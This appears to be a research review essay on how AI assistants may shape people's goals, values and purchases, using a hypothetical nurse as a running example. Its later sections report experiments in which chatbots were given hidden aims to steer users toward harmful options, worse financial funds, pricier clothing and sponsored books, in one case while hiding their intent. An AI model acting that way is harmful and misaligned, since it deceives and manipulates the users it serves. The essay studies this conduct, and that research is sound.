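People who chose their own goal rated their motivation at a median of 8 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for those whose goal was chosen by the algorithm and 6 for those whose goal was chosen at random. They also planned to spend a median of eight hours on their goal in the coming week, compared with two hours in the algorithm group. Motivation did not differ detectably between the algorithm and random groups, which suggests that the algorithm's way of choosing was not the main reason for the lower motivation.

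Participants had come up with all of these goals themselves, so people may lose enthusiasm even for their own ideas when something else sets their priorities. A simpler explanation is that minor goals are likely to motivate people less, whoever picks them. The third group rated their most important goal, while the application could recommend any of five or more and tended to favour small goals that people could finish quickly.

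It is also uncertain whether ownership affected action, because the experiment didn't randomize ownership. Chi and colleagues measured ownership two weeks before they asked about action, so the actions can't have caused the ownership. But a badly chosen goal could have lowered both. If so, making people feel more ownership of that goal, for example by having them reword it, might do little to change what they did.

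### When AI asks questions and people set the goals

An assistant can also help without writing the goal. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 UK adults to one of five chatbots in December 2024. Participants chose a goal, such as running a marathon or learning a programming language, and made an if-then plan linking a specific action to a specific situation. The chatbots that used AI ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Independent raters scored how specific the goals were and how complete the plans were, each from 0 to 4.

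| Type of chatbot | Goal specificity | Plan quality | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with written instructions | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Scripted step-by-step guidance, without AI | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance plus AI suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance plus AI feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| Guidance, suggestions and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Feedback did the most to make goals well-formed. For example, when a goal lacked a deadline, the feedback chatbot asked when the person wanted to achieve it. The chatbot had instructions not to offer its own examples. Suggestions did not detectably improve on scripted guidance. An assistant can therefore help someone produce a much better-formed goal while letting them decide its content.

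The goals were better formed, but people's intention to act on them was about half a standard deviation lower with the full chatbot than with the form. Commitment did not rise either. The published averages for commitment fall from 4.22 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, but the mediation analysis gives a drop of 0.10 points, so it is unclear whether commitment fell by a meaningful amount.

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that intention may have been lower because the more elaborate chatbots made people feel less autonomous, or because working out the details showed people how much effort their goals would take. The averages fit the second explanation somewhat better, because intention was already lower with the scripted chatbot, which contained no AI. If so, some of the drop in intention may be welcome. Someone who becomes less keen on a marathon after working out the training schedule has a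 more realistic view of the effort involved, and may be glad to have learned this early.

### The AI coaching trial

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) tested whether AI help affects what people achieve. The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed adults from the United Kingdom and the United States to three groups and asked each person to set three career goals for the coming month. One group typed in their goals with no support. Another first answered written questions about their career, the activities that energised them and their priorities, and considered whether they really wanted each goal or only felt they should. The third discussed similar topics with "Leon", an AI career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which then helped them put their goals into words. These conversations lasted about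 22 minutes on average.

The analysis included the 323 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks.

| Average | No support | Written questionnaire | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1–7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Self-concordance at the start (−8 to +8) | 1.76 | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| Felt accountability after two weeks (1–7) | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| Goal specificity (0–4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |

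People with the AI coach reported more progress than people with no support (d = 0.33, confidence interval roughly 0.06 to 0.60). They did not clearly report more than people who answered a written questionnaire (d = 0.08, roughly −0.19 to 0.35), so the coach may have been modestly better than the questionnaire, about as good, or slightly worse. The questionnaire group also reported more progress than people with no support, but that difference could have been due to chance.

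Uneven dropout makes the comparison with the questionnaire group harder to interpret. The application required that group to spend at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 of the 84 people who abandoned the first session were in it. Those who stayed in the group may have been unusually conscientious, and so more likely to make progress anyway.

The clearest advantage of the coach, Leon, over the questionnaire was in how accountable people felt. Right after setting their goals, people who had talked to Leon felt more strongly that the system would hold them accountable (d = 0.43 compared with the questionnaire and 0.68 compared with no support). This feeling faded, and after two weeks there was no longer a detectable difference between the coach and questionnaire groups.

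The paper's title attributes the improvement to accountability, but the evidence for this is mixed. Accountability had a detectable indirect effect when the coach was compared with the questionnaire, but overall progress did not clearly differ between the two. Progress did differ between the coach and no support, but the indirect effect in that comparison could have been due to chance.

Self-concordance did not differ detectably between the groups. Schimpf and colleagues suggest there was little room for improvement because everyone chose their own goals. But they report the combined score, which can hide changes in people's reasons for pursuing their goals. Someone who feels answerable to a chatbot may pursue a goal partly to avoid letting it down, so the coach could have increased both conviction and guilt without changing the score.

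### Why the two trials are compatible

Differences in how the AIs helped may explain why AI help reduced action in one trial and increased progress in the other. GPT-5.2 wrote finished goals that people had to accept as they were, while Leon asked questions and had instructions to let users decide what mattered most. Leon's users could therefore follow all three routes to ownership, but the coaching trial didn't measure whether they felt more ownership as a result.

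The comparison groups also differed. Chi and colleagues' self-writers had reflected on their year and read advice on writing goals, which made them more like the coaching trial's questionnaire group than its group with no support. People with AI-written goals did worse than those who had reflected in writing, while people with an AI coach did about as well. The coach had a clear benefit only over no support. Chi and colleagues had no such group, so AI-written goals might still help someone who would otherwise never set a goal.

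Chi and colleagues recommend that an assistant help people refine their own draft rather than generate one for them. They also suggest asking users "Does this feel like your goal?" and working further on any goal that doesn't. Their experiment didn't test either idea. The feedback chatbot is the best evidence that an assistant can improve a goal that a person has already chosen, and the coaching trial suggests that people who set goals this way can go on to make progress. Neither shows that refinement preserves ownership. An assistant can also influence a goal a great deal through edits. The nurse might draft "find a job with better hours" and accept a series of small changes that end with "apply for a part-time management degree by March".

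### Did anyone's existing goals change?

Neither trial shows whether people's existing goals moved toward an AI's. Chi and colleagues excluded anyone who had already made New Year's resolutions, so that participants would set their goals during the experiment. They didn't ask the remaining participants what they wanted before GPT-5.2 produced its goals, or whether they gave up anything to pursue those goals. In the coaching trial, people were also asked for new goals, and progress was measured only on those. Someone could have made excellent progress on a goal from Leon while abandoning one she had cared about for years.

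The researchers in the coaching trial asked people to set career goals, but 40% of the goals in the AI group had nothing to do with work, compared with 13% in the group with no support and 11% in the questionnaire group. Fitness and health goals made up 15% of the AI group's goals and about 1% of each other group's. An AI model classified the goals without being given the group they came from, and nobody checked its classifications by hand.

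Schimpf and colleagues think the conversations uncovered priorities that people found meaningful. This is plausible, because Leon had instructions to follow users' lead if they cared more about something other than work, while no one told the other groups that this was allowed. In the AI group, people with at least one non-career goal also had higher self-concordance than those with only career goals. But people would also have scored higher if Leon had talked them into goals they then came to believe in. Without a record of what people wanted beforehand, we can't tell whether a new fitness goal was an old wish, a product of the conversation or both.

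### Low ownership as resistance

Feeling little ownership of an AI-written goal is a drawback for someone who wants help getting things done. But if the concern is that AI might replace people's goals, low ownership may be a sign that people are resisting its influence. If a nurse retypes an AI-written goal about managing a ward, decides it isn't for her, and has forgotten it two weeks later, she has kept the goals she had, even though her low score on an ownership scale would count as a failure of the assistant.

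By this reasoning, the more worrying participants in Chi and colleagues' experiment are among the 46.6% who acted on at least two AI-written goals. Some would have done the same things anyway, and others may have been grateful for a good idea. But some may have started pursuing aims that a model derived from a short account of their past year, and that they would reject on reflection. The experiment can't distinguish between these groups, and those who embraced their new goals most fully would presumably report high ownership.

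Developers who try to increase felt ownership could therefore weaken a useful defence. Chi and colleagues suggest that assistants with access to a person's history and values might write goals that feel more like the person's own. Such goals might suit people better, but they might also be harder to recognise as someone else's, just as suggestions in a writer's own style seem to have been easier to accept. If the assistant had proposed the management degree in the nurse's own words and linked it to her complaints about the ward, she might have rated her ownership of the goal 7 out of 7 even if she had never wanted to be a manager.

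## Can people tell which goals and choices came from them?

People often can't tell which goals and choices came from them, at least when their preferences are weak. A nurse who sincerely says that a goal was her own idea may be wrong. To check such reports, researchers need to know where a choice really came from, so they secretly swap people's choices, steer people toward an option, or record who chose what and later test whether people remember. Most of these experiments involve faces, playing cards or political opinions, and researchers disagree about how often people really fail to notice that a choice wasn't their own.

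### Defending a choice you didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked people to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

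Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Participants sounded as confident and gave as much detail when explaining choices they hadn't made as when explaining real ones. Some praised features that only the swapped face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as its smile, while looking at a solemn one. So if the nurse can fluently explain why she wants to manage a ward, that is weak evidence that she wanted to before the assistant mentioned it.

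### Swapped preferences between AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with text. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair, a kind of judgement companies use to train AI models. They then had to justify ten of their choices. For four of these, the page showed only the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

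Workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% confidence interval 86 to 94%). Wu used AI models to sort each written justification by the answer it described.

| What the justification contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A report that this was the wrong answer | 9% |
| Details from the answer the worker had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 21% |
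| Only vague praise that would fit either answer | 35.5% |

Workers clearly argued for the swapped answer in only about a fifth of cases. In about a third, they reported nothing wrong, but part of the original choice survived. Eleven workers made all 18 reports. Nine others, who had reported none of the four swaps, described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

Many of these preferences were probably weak to begin with. The workers agreed with earlier judgements of the same answers only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Someone who barely prefers one answer to another has little reason to object to a swap. The 91% figure shows how readily people accept a replacement for a weak preference during paid work, but we can't assume they would overlook a change to an important personal goal.

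### Noticing without saying so

Some people who seem blind to a swap may notice it but not say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this in two experiments with 64 people in total, one using colour photographs and the other faces. As usual, they didn't tell participants to look out for errors. Participants reported 56% to 60% of the swaps at the time. After revealing the trick, the researchers asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair.

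With the colour photographs, people correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, but with the faces they identified only 29%. Participants' pupils also widened after unreported swaps, which is a common sign of surprise. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Overall, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about 65% of the swaps they didn't report.

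That estimate may be too high, because participants knew about the swaps by the time they took the memory test. Some may have remembered the photograph they were shown and only then realised that they wouldn't have chosen it. Still, Grassi and colleagues make a good case that failing to report a swap is poor evidence of having missed it. The nurse might similarly notice that an assistant has misunderstood her and go along with it because correcting it seems too much trouble.

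It is less clear whether people are more likely to notice a swap when the choice matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and another in which people caught nearly all changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. But in their own experiment, offering money made no detectable difference, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no effect of personal relevance. Confidence is a better predictor, since several studies have found that people are more likely to object when they were sure of their original choice.

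An assistant can accidentally make something like a swap when it summarises a conversation. The nurse would surely object if the assistant wrote that she wanted to leave healthcare. But if she had said "maybe something with regular hours" and the assistant wrote "you want to move into management", she might not correct it.

### What happens after people accept a swap

Accepting an altered answer as their own can change what people think later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people at a Swedish university to rate 12 political proposals on a tablet. The software moved two of each person's ratings to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four ratings with them, including those two. Participants accepted 52% of the altered ratings as their own. They rated the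 same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

After a week, 41% of the ratings on proposals where people had accepted an altered answer were still on the opposite side from where they began, compared with 12% on proposals where the software had left their answer alone. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people had been less confident about the answers whose alteration they accepted. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the software chose at random which to alter. By that comparison, the alterations shifted attitudes by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes and about 5 points after a week.

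Half of the participants had to give reasons for each answer, while the others only had to confirm it. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who gave reasons initially shifted about 10 points further. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. However, across all the altered answers in the first experiment, including those that people corrected, giving reasons made no detectable difference. Giving reasons may have strengthened the shift in people who had already accepted the alteration. If the same is true of goals, an assistant that asks "What appeals to you about management?" could strengthen a wish that it introduced.

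People may also misremember what they originally said. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who had accepted altered answers later remembered 68% of them in the altered direction, while their answers changed for only 19% of the unaltered statements. What the nurse remembers in March about her goals in January therefore can't replace an answer recorded in January.

The effects on larger commitments are mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered 113 people's answers to a survey about campaign issues during the 2010 Swedish election, so that their overall score favoured the side they opposed. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain, and 92% accepted the overall score. Afterwards, 10% had switched their voting intention to the other side, and another 19% who had supported a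 side were now undecided. The paper also reports that 48% were open to switching, but this figure includes people who were undecided from the start.

Before an Argentine election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). In face-to-face interviews with 56 people, participants missed 60% of the altered answers, but nobody who supported a candidate changed their voting intention. Some said the questions hadn't touched on their real political beliefs. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

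People can evidently accept a changed answer about petrol taxes and still keep the loyalty that matters more to them. Similarly, a nurse might let an assistant change which course she takes and still be committed to getting home in time for dinner with her children.

### Magicians' forcing

Magicians have long used techniques called forcing, which lead spectators to a particular card while letting them feel they chose it. In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn divide these techniques into those that influence the spectator's decision and those that make the decision irrelevant.

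Gestures and wording that suggest a card can influence which one people choose. In *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, Pailhès and Kuhn tested a routine that hints at the three of diamonds. According to Medical Xpress (2020), 17.8% of the audience chose that card, compared with the 1.9% we would expect if people picked at random from 52 cards. The routine clearly influenced the group as a whole, but these figures don't show which individuals it influenced, because some people would have picked that card anyway.

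The layout of options can influence a decision. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2021), a magician laid four cards face down in a row and asked people to push one forward. The third card from their left is the easiest for most right-handed people to reach, so magicians expect many people to choose it. People who chose it felt as free as those who chose another card, and they underestimated how many others would choose it too.

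In a technique called Equivoque, a person's choices don't affect the outcome. In the first of three experiments, the experimenter laid out four cards and asked each participant to touch two. If the target card was one of them, she kept those two and removed the others. If not, she removed the two the participant had touched. She then asked the participant to touch one of the remaining two, and kept or removed it so that the target was left.

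The 97 people in the analysis rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at 80 out of 100, on average, and their influence over the final card at 53. Participants felt freer than the rest when the experimenter kept the cards from one step and removed the card from the other, even though this should have made the trick easiest to spot. Across all three experiments, participants failed to notice such inconsistencies. In the third experiment, which used items that people might already have preferences about, the technique didn't significantly change how much they liked the item they ended up with.

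A conversation about careers could work in a similar way without anyone intending it to. If the nurse says she enjoys training junior staff, the assistant replies that managers do a lot of training. If she says the rota is a mess, it replies that a manager could fix it. She answers freely, and each reply follows from what she said, but either answer leads to management. She may reasonably feel that she steered the conversation, and she would have to try different answers to find out that she hadn't.

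Experiments on forcing also suggest how to measure influence without asking people whether they noticed it. Researchers could randomly assign people to assistants that favour different goals, then compare how many people adopt each goal. As with the three of diamonds, the comparison would show how much the assistants influenced the group, but not which people's goals they had changed.

### Biased autocomplete

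Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with opinions. Their two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had 2,582 people write short essays on social issues, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others saw sentence completions suggested by an AI that the researchers had instructed to favor one side. When one person typed "In my view," the AI suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

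According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions later rated their own position almost half a point closer to the AI's, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who didn't. This included people who hadn't accepted any of the suggestions. Researchers therefore can't measure an assistant's influence just by counting how many of its words end up in a person's text.

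About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". This suggests that few recognised the bias, although the influence may have affected their answers, since a one-sided argument can seem balanced to someone it has just persuaded. A disclaimer like those on chatbots, warning that they can make mistakes, did not protect people.

The result fits an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Neither experiment was about personal goals, and people may have firmer views about their own careers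 than about social media.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, now writes down his own thoughts before using AI so that he knows the initial idea is his. The nurse could have done the same before opening the chatbot.

### Remembering assigned tasks as chosen

In 1994, the psychologists Julius Kuhl and Miguel Kazén published a method for testing whether people mistake other people's goals for their own. Nicola Baumann and Kuhl developed it further in 2003, calling this kind of mistake self-infiltration. The basic procedure is as follows:

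1. A participant imagines being a secretary and looks through a list of simple office tasks.
2. She chooses some of the tasks to do later.
3. The experimenter, acting as her boss, assigns her some of the others. The rest are left over.
4. In a surprise memory test, she goes through the list again and says which tasks she chose herself.

The measure is how much more often she claims an assigned task than one that was left over. Suppose two people each choose ten tasks, are assigned ten and have ten left over:

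| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen tasks remembered as chosen | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Assigned tasks remembered as chosen | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Left-over tasks remembered as chosen | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Self-infiltration | 40% − 10% = 30 points | 40% − 40% = 0 points |

Both people wrongly say they chose four of the tasks they were assigned. But the second is just as likely to claim tasks that nobody gave her, so she probably has a poor memory or says "I chose that" whenever she is unsure. Only the first seems to have mistaken the boss's wishes for her own. With ten tasks of each kind, one answer changes the score by ten points, so the method is better for comparing groups than for diagnosing individuals.

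Kuhl and Kazén found that people who have difficulty putting worries aside and acting on their intentions more often mistook assigned tasks for ones they had chosen. Baumann and Kuhl found that such people were especially prone to make this mistake about unattractive tasks when they were sad. If this also applies to advice from AI, people who turn to an assistant when they are sad may be among the least able to tell later which ideas were theirs.

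Familiarity could explain some of these errors. Assigning a task draws attention to it, so the participant may later recognise it and guess that she chose it. Researchers could check this by having the boss mention some of the left-over tasks without assigning them. If participants claimed to have chosen those tasks as often as the assigned ones, the assignment itself would not be the cause.

To adapt the test to AI, researchers could first have people write down their current goals. They would then list other plausible goals for each person and randomly select half for an assistant to suggest in conversation. Two weeks later, each person would see a mixed list of their original goals, the suggested goals and the unmentioned ones, and mark those they had thought of before the conversation. Some people will truthfully claim a suggested goal because they had already considered it but forgot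 to write it down. This should be equally common for the unmentioned goals, so subtracting the number of unmentioned goals claimed from the number of suggested goals claimed would correct for it on average.

Researchers should ask separately who first raised a goal and who decided to pursue it. In the office version, "Did you choose this?" has a correct answer, because the boss imposed some of the tasks. But the nurse chose her management degree no matter who suggested it, so a "yes" from her would not show where the idea came from.

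*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest existing test with AI. In it, 184 people came up with ideas and elaborated on them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they remembered the source of their work less accurately when AI had been involved, and they did worst when they had used AI for only the idea or only the elaboration. Many conversations about goals are mixed in this way. For example, the nurse complained about night shifts and the assistant turned her complaint into a career plan, so she may have particular trouble remembering which parts were hers.

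### Unnoticed influence can be welcome

None of these methods shows that an influence was bad for the person. People forget who recommended their favourite novel or first suggested that they would make a good teacher, and few would give up the novel or the career if reminded. A nurse who wrongly remembers the degree as her own idea may have fully internalized a goal that suits her, while another may remember when the assistant suggested it and still regret following the suggestion.

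The nurse may have spent weeks giving friends reasons for wanting the degree before a researcher applies the historical test and tells her how her goal came about. Giving those reasons could have strengthened her attachment to the degree. It would therefore help to question her before she talks to the assistant as well. A researcher could ask, for example, whether she would mind an assistant raising a change of career when she had only asked about her rota. Her answer might be too general to settle what she would think of this particular degree, but the assistant's suggestion could not have influenced it.

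## Does a conversation with AI change what people value, want and do?

Experiments show that a conversation with AI can change, at least for a while, which values people put first, how wrong they think an act is and what they buy. Many participants didn't notice any influence. We learn less about goals, because none of the experiments recorded what people were aiming for in their own lives and then checked whether a conversation had changed it.

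### Measuring which values come first

The revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire consists of 57 short descriptions of people. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three descriptions cover each of 19 values, and most of the values fall into four groups:

- Openness to Change, such as independence and excitement
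- Self-Enhancement, such as achievement and power
- Conservation, such as security and tradition
- Self-Transcendence, such as caring for other people and for nature

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement make up personal focus, and the other two groups make up social focus.

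The questionnaire measures priorities, so only relative ratings matter. Someone who rates every description 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every description 3. Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating from her scores. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, also combined the four groups into one score, weighting each by its number of items:

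personal focus = (4 × Openness + 3 × Self-Enhancement) / 7 − (5 × Conservation + 5 × Self-Transcendence) / 10

Suppose the nurse's average ratings are 4.0 for Openness to Change, 3.0 for Self-Enhancement, 4.2 for Conservation and 5.0 for Self-Transcendence. Her score is 3.57 − 4.60 = −1.03, so she gives more weight to other people than to herself. If her rating for Self-Enhancement rose to 4.0 and nothing else changed, her score would be −0.60. She would still be on the social side, but 0.43 points closer to the middle.

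### An assistant that recommends nothing

The autocomplete that shifted people's opinions was instructed to favour one side, whereas Rahman and colleagues tested an assistant instructed not to. They asked 200 American adults to read three dilemmas from real online posts. In one, someone had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner liked where they lived. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice for the person facing it and filled in a different third of the values questionnaire.

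Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For up to ten minutes, 150 people discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the post. The chatbots were instructed to help people think without recommending an action or arguing for any value.

People who had talked to a chatbot shifted toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who had read the text (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The largest shift, in the ChatGPT group, was the same size as the nurse's in the example above, but the shifts did not differ detectably between the three chatbots. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for Self-Enhancement. Ratings for Self-Transcendence fell relative to people's average ratings, but mainly because those averages rose, so participants did not clearly report caring less about others.

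By the next dilemma, the difference between the chatbot groups and the reading group was close to zero. About two-thirds of the gap closed because the chatbot groups moved back, and the rest because the reading group had drifted toward personal focus. The extra effect of the conversation had worn off, although people's priorities were not quite where they had started.

People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities changed. Participants rated it on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence, trust and the quality of its answers. Together, these ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how much people's priorities changed, which could easily have been chance. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have learned almost nothing about which users had changed, although a sample of 150 could have missed a weak relationship.

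The cause of the shift is less clear. Conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading and required people to put thoughts into words, so any extra reflection might have had the same effect. Another explanation, from Rahman and colleagues, is that chatbots tend to express the values of Western, individualistic societies. That would explain why all three chatbots moved people in the same direction, but the experiment can't confirm it.

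Participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. But the researchers did not score whether the advice favoured the personal or the social side, so we don't know whether the shift in values affected what people recommended, let alone what they would have done themselves.

A temporary shift could have lasting effects if someone makes a commitment during it. The nurse might care a little more about achievement for half an hour after talking to the assistant. If she pays a deposit on the degree in that half hour, she will still have paid it when her priorities return to normal.

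### Moral judgements two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that tried to steer people toward a particular view. The researchers showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. They then spoke to the chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

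After four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's judgement without saying so. It argued for a stricter view if the first rating was below 5 and a more lenient one if it was above 5. After the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated the same acts again.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
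|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The persuasion seems to have worked in both directions and lasted, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Ratings depend partly on chance, such as a person's mood that day. Someone who would usually rate the manager's favouritism at 6 may give it 8 on a bad day, and she will probably give a lower rating next time even if nothing persuades her. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Because the chatbot always argued against the person's first rating, regression would move ratings in the direction the chatbot argued for.

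The steady average after neutral chats does not rule this out, because high ratings that tend to fall could cancel out low ones that tend to rise. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral-chat scenarios into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Five minutes later, neither group's ratings had changed detectably, but the ratings the chatbot had argued against had changed. The difference was clear for stricter judgements and only just statistically significant for more lenient ones. This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

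The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. By two weeks, high ratings in the neutral-chat scenarios had fallen as well. Teng and colleagues point out that ratings in the persuasion scenarios held steady over the same period, and conclude that the effect persisted. But this comparison starts after the conversation, so persuasion may have lowered ratings early, with the neutral-chat ratings falling to a similar level later. Comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both sets of scenarios would test this, but the paper does not report that comparison. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided the problem.

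Even if the effect lasted, it was narrow. The chatbot had little effect on how much punishment people thought the acts deserved, although judgements of punishment and immorality are closely related. A judgement about one manager's favouritism is also much more specific than a value in Schwartz's sense. If an assistant persuaded the nurse that leaving bedside care wasn't selfish, she would have one less objection to the management degree, but she still might not want to leave.

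Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that participants were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

### Assistants with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied hypothetical choices rather than judgements. They gave 233 people scenarios about either shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario included a description of the imaginary user's needs and four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation with an assistant running on GPT-4o.

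Some participants used a neutral assistant, while others used one with a hidden aim of steering them toward a particular harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the hidden-aim assistant, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the shopping scenarios, they switched in about 61% of cases with the hidden-aim assistant, compared with 28% (in the paper's results) or 36% (in its abstract) with the neutral one. The exact size of the shopping effect is therefore uncertain, but it was large either way.

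A third version of the assistant had both the hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips. It was no more effective overall than the version with only the hidden aim, so a hidden aim may be enough to make a model manipulative. More than three-quarters of the people who talked to either manipulative assistant still found it helpful.

These participants were choosing for an imaginary user whose needs the researchers had specified. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose for themselves, and their choices affected how much money they earned. They picked one of two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For the amount each person had decided to invest, one fund paid more however the index performed, but this was hard to see from the fees.

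A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, compared with no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by 29.3 points. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. Human advisers who earned a commission for promoting a fund also influenced people, but less than the chatbot did.

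The people who chose the worse fund presumably still wanted more money, like everyone else in this experiment. The chatbot changed how they pursued that goal, but not the goal itself. Similarly, an assistant with a hidden aim might persuade the nurse to take an expensive course when a cheaper one would qualify her for the same job. That would seriously harm her, but she would still want to run a ward.

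### Shopping with real money

Preferences about clothes and books are less fixed than preferences about money, so an assistant has more room to change what a shopper is looking for. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) compared ordinary online search with help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people toward expensive products. Each of the 265 participants had 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep what they didn't spend, according to a later article by Zac and Gal.

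People with AI help spent more than people who used search, and those with the steering version spent over one euro more on average. The products they bought had no better user ratings. Participants with AI help spent more even though they trusted the AI less than others trusted ordinary search.

Part of the explanation is that the assistants directed people to well-known brands. The wording of the advice may also have mattered. An assistant told one participant who wanted a black T-shirt that it might be worth paying a little extra for one that would last. If she had only wanted something cheap, the assistant had introduced durability as a new aim. She might be grateful, since a durable T-shirt can save money. The experiment measured what people spent, so it doesn't show whether their aims changed or they simply saw more expensive T-shirts.

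*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to testing whether people endorsed the choices they had been steered toward. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

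| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
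| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Because sponsorship was assigned at random, people's existing tastes can't explain the difference. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect, so knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intent, but its rate was still nearly twice that of search.

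Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Around a third kept the book, however they had chosen it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among people who had used any of the three persuasive chatbots, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. It fell by about one point among people who had used search.

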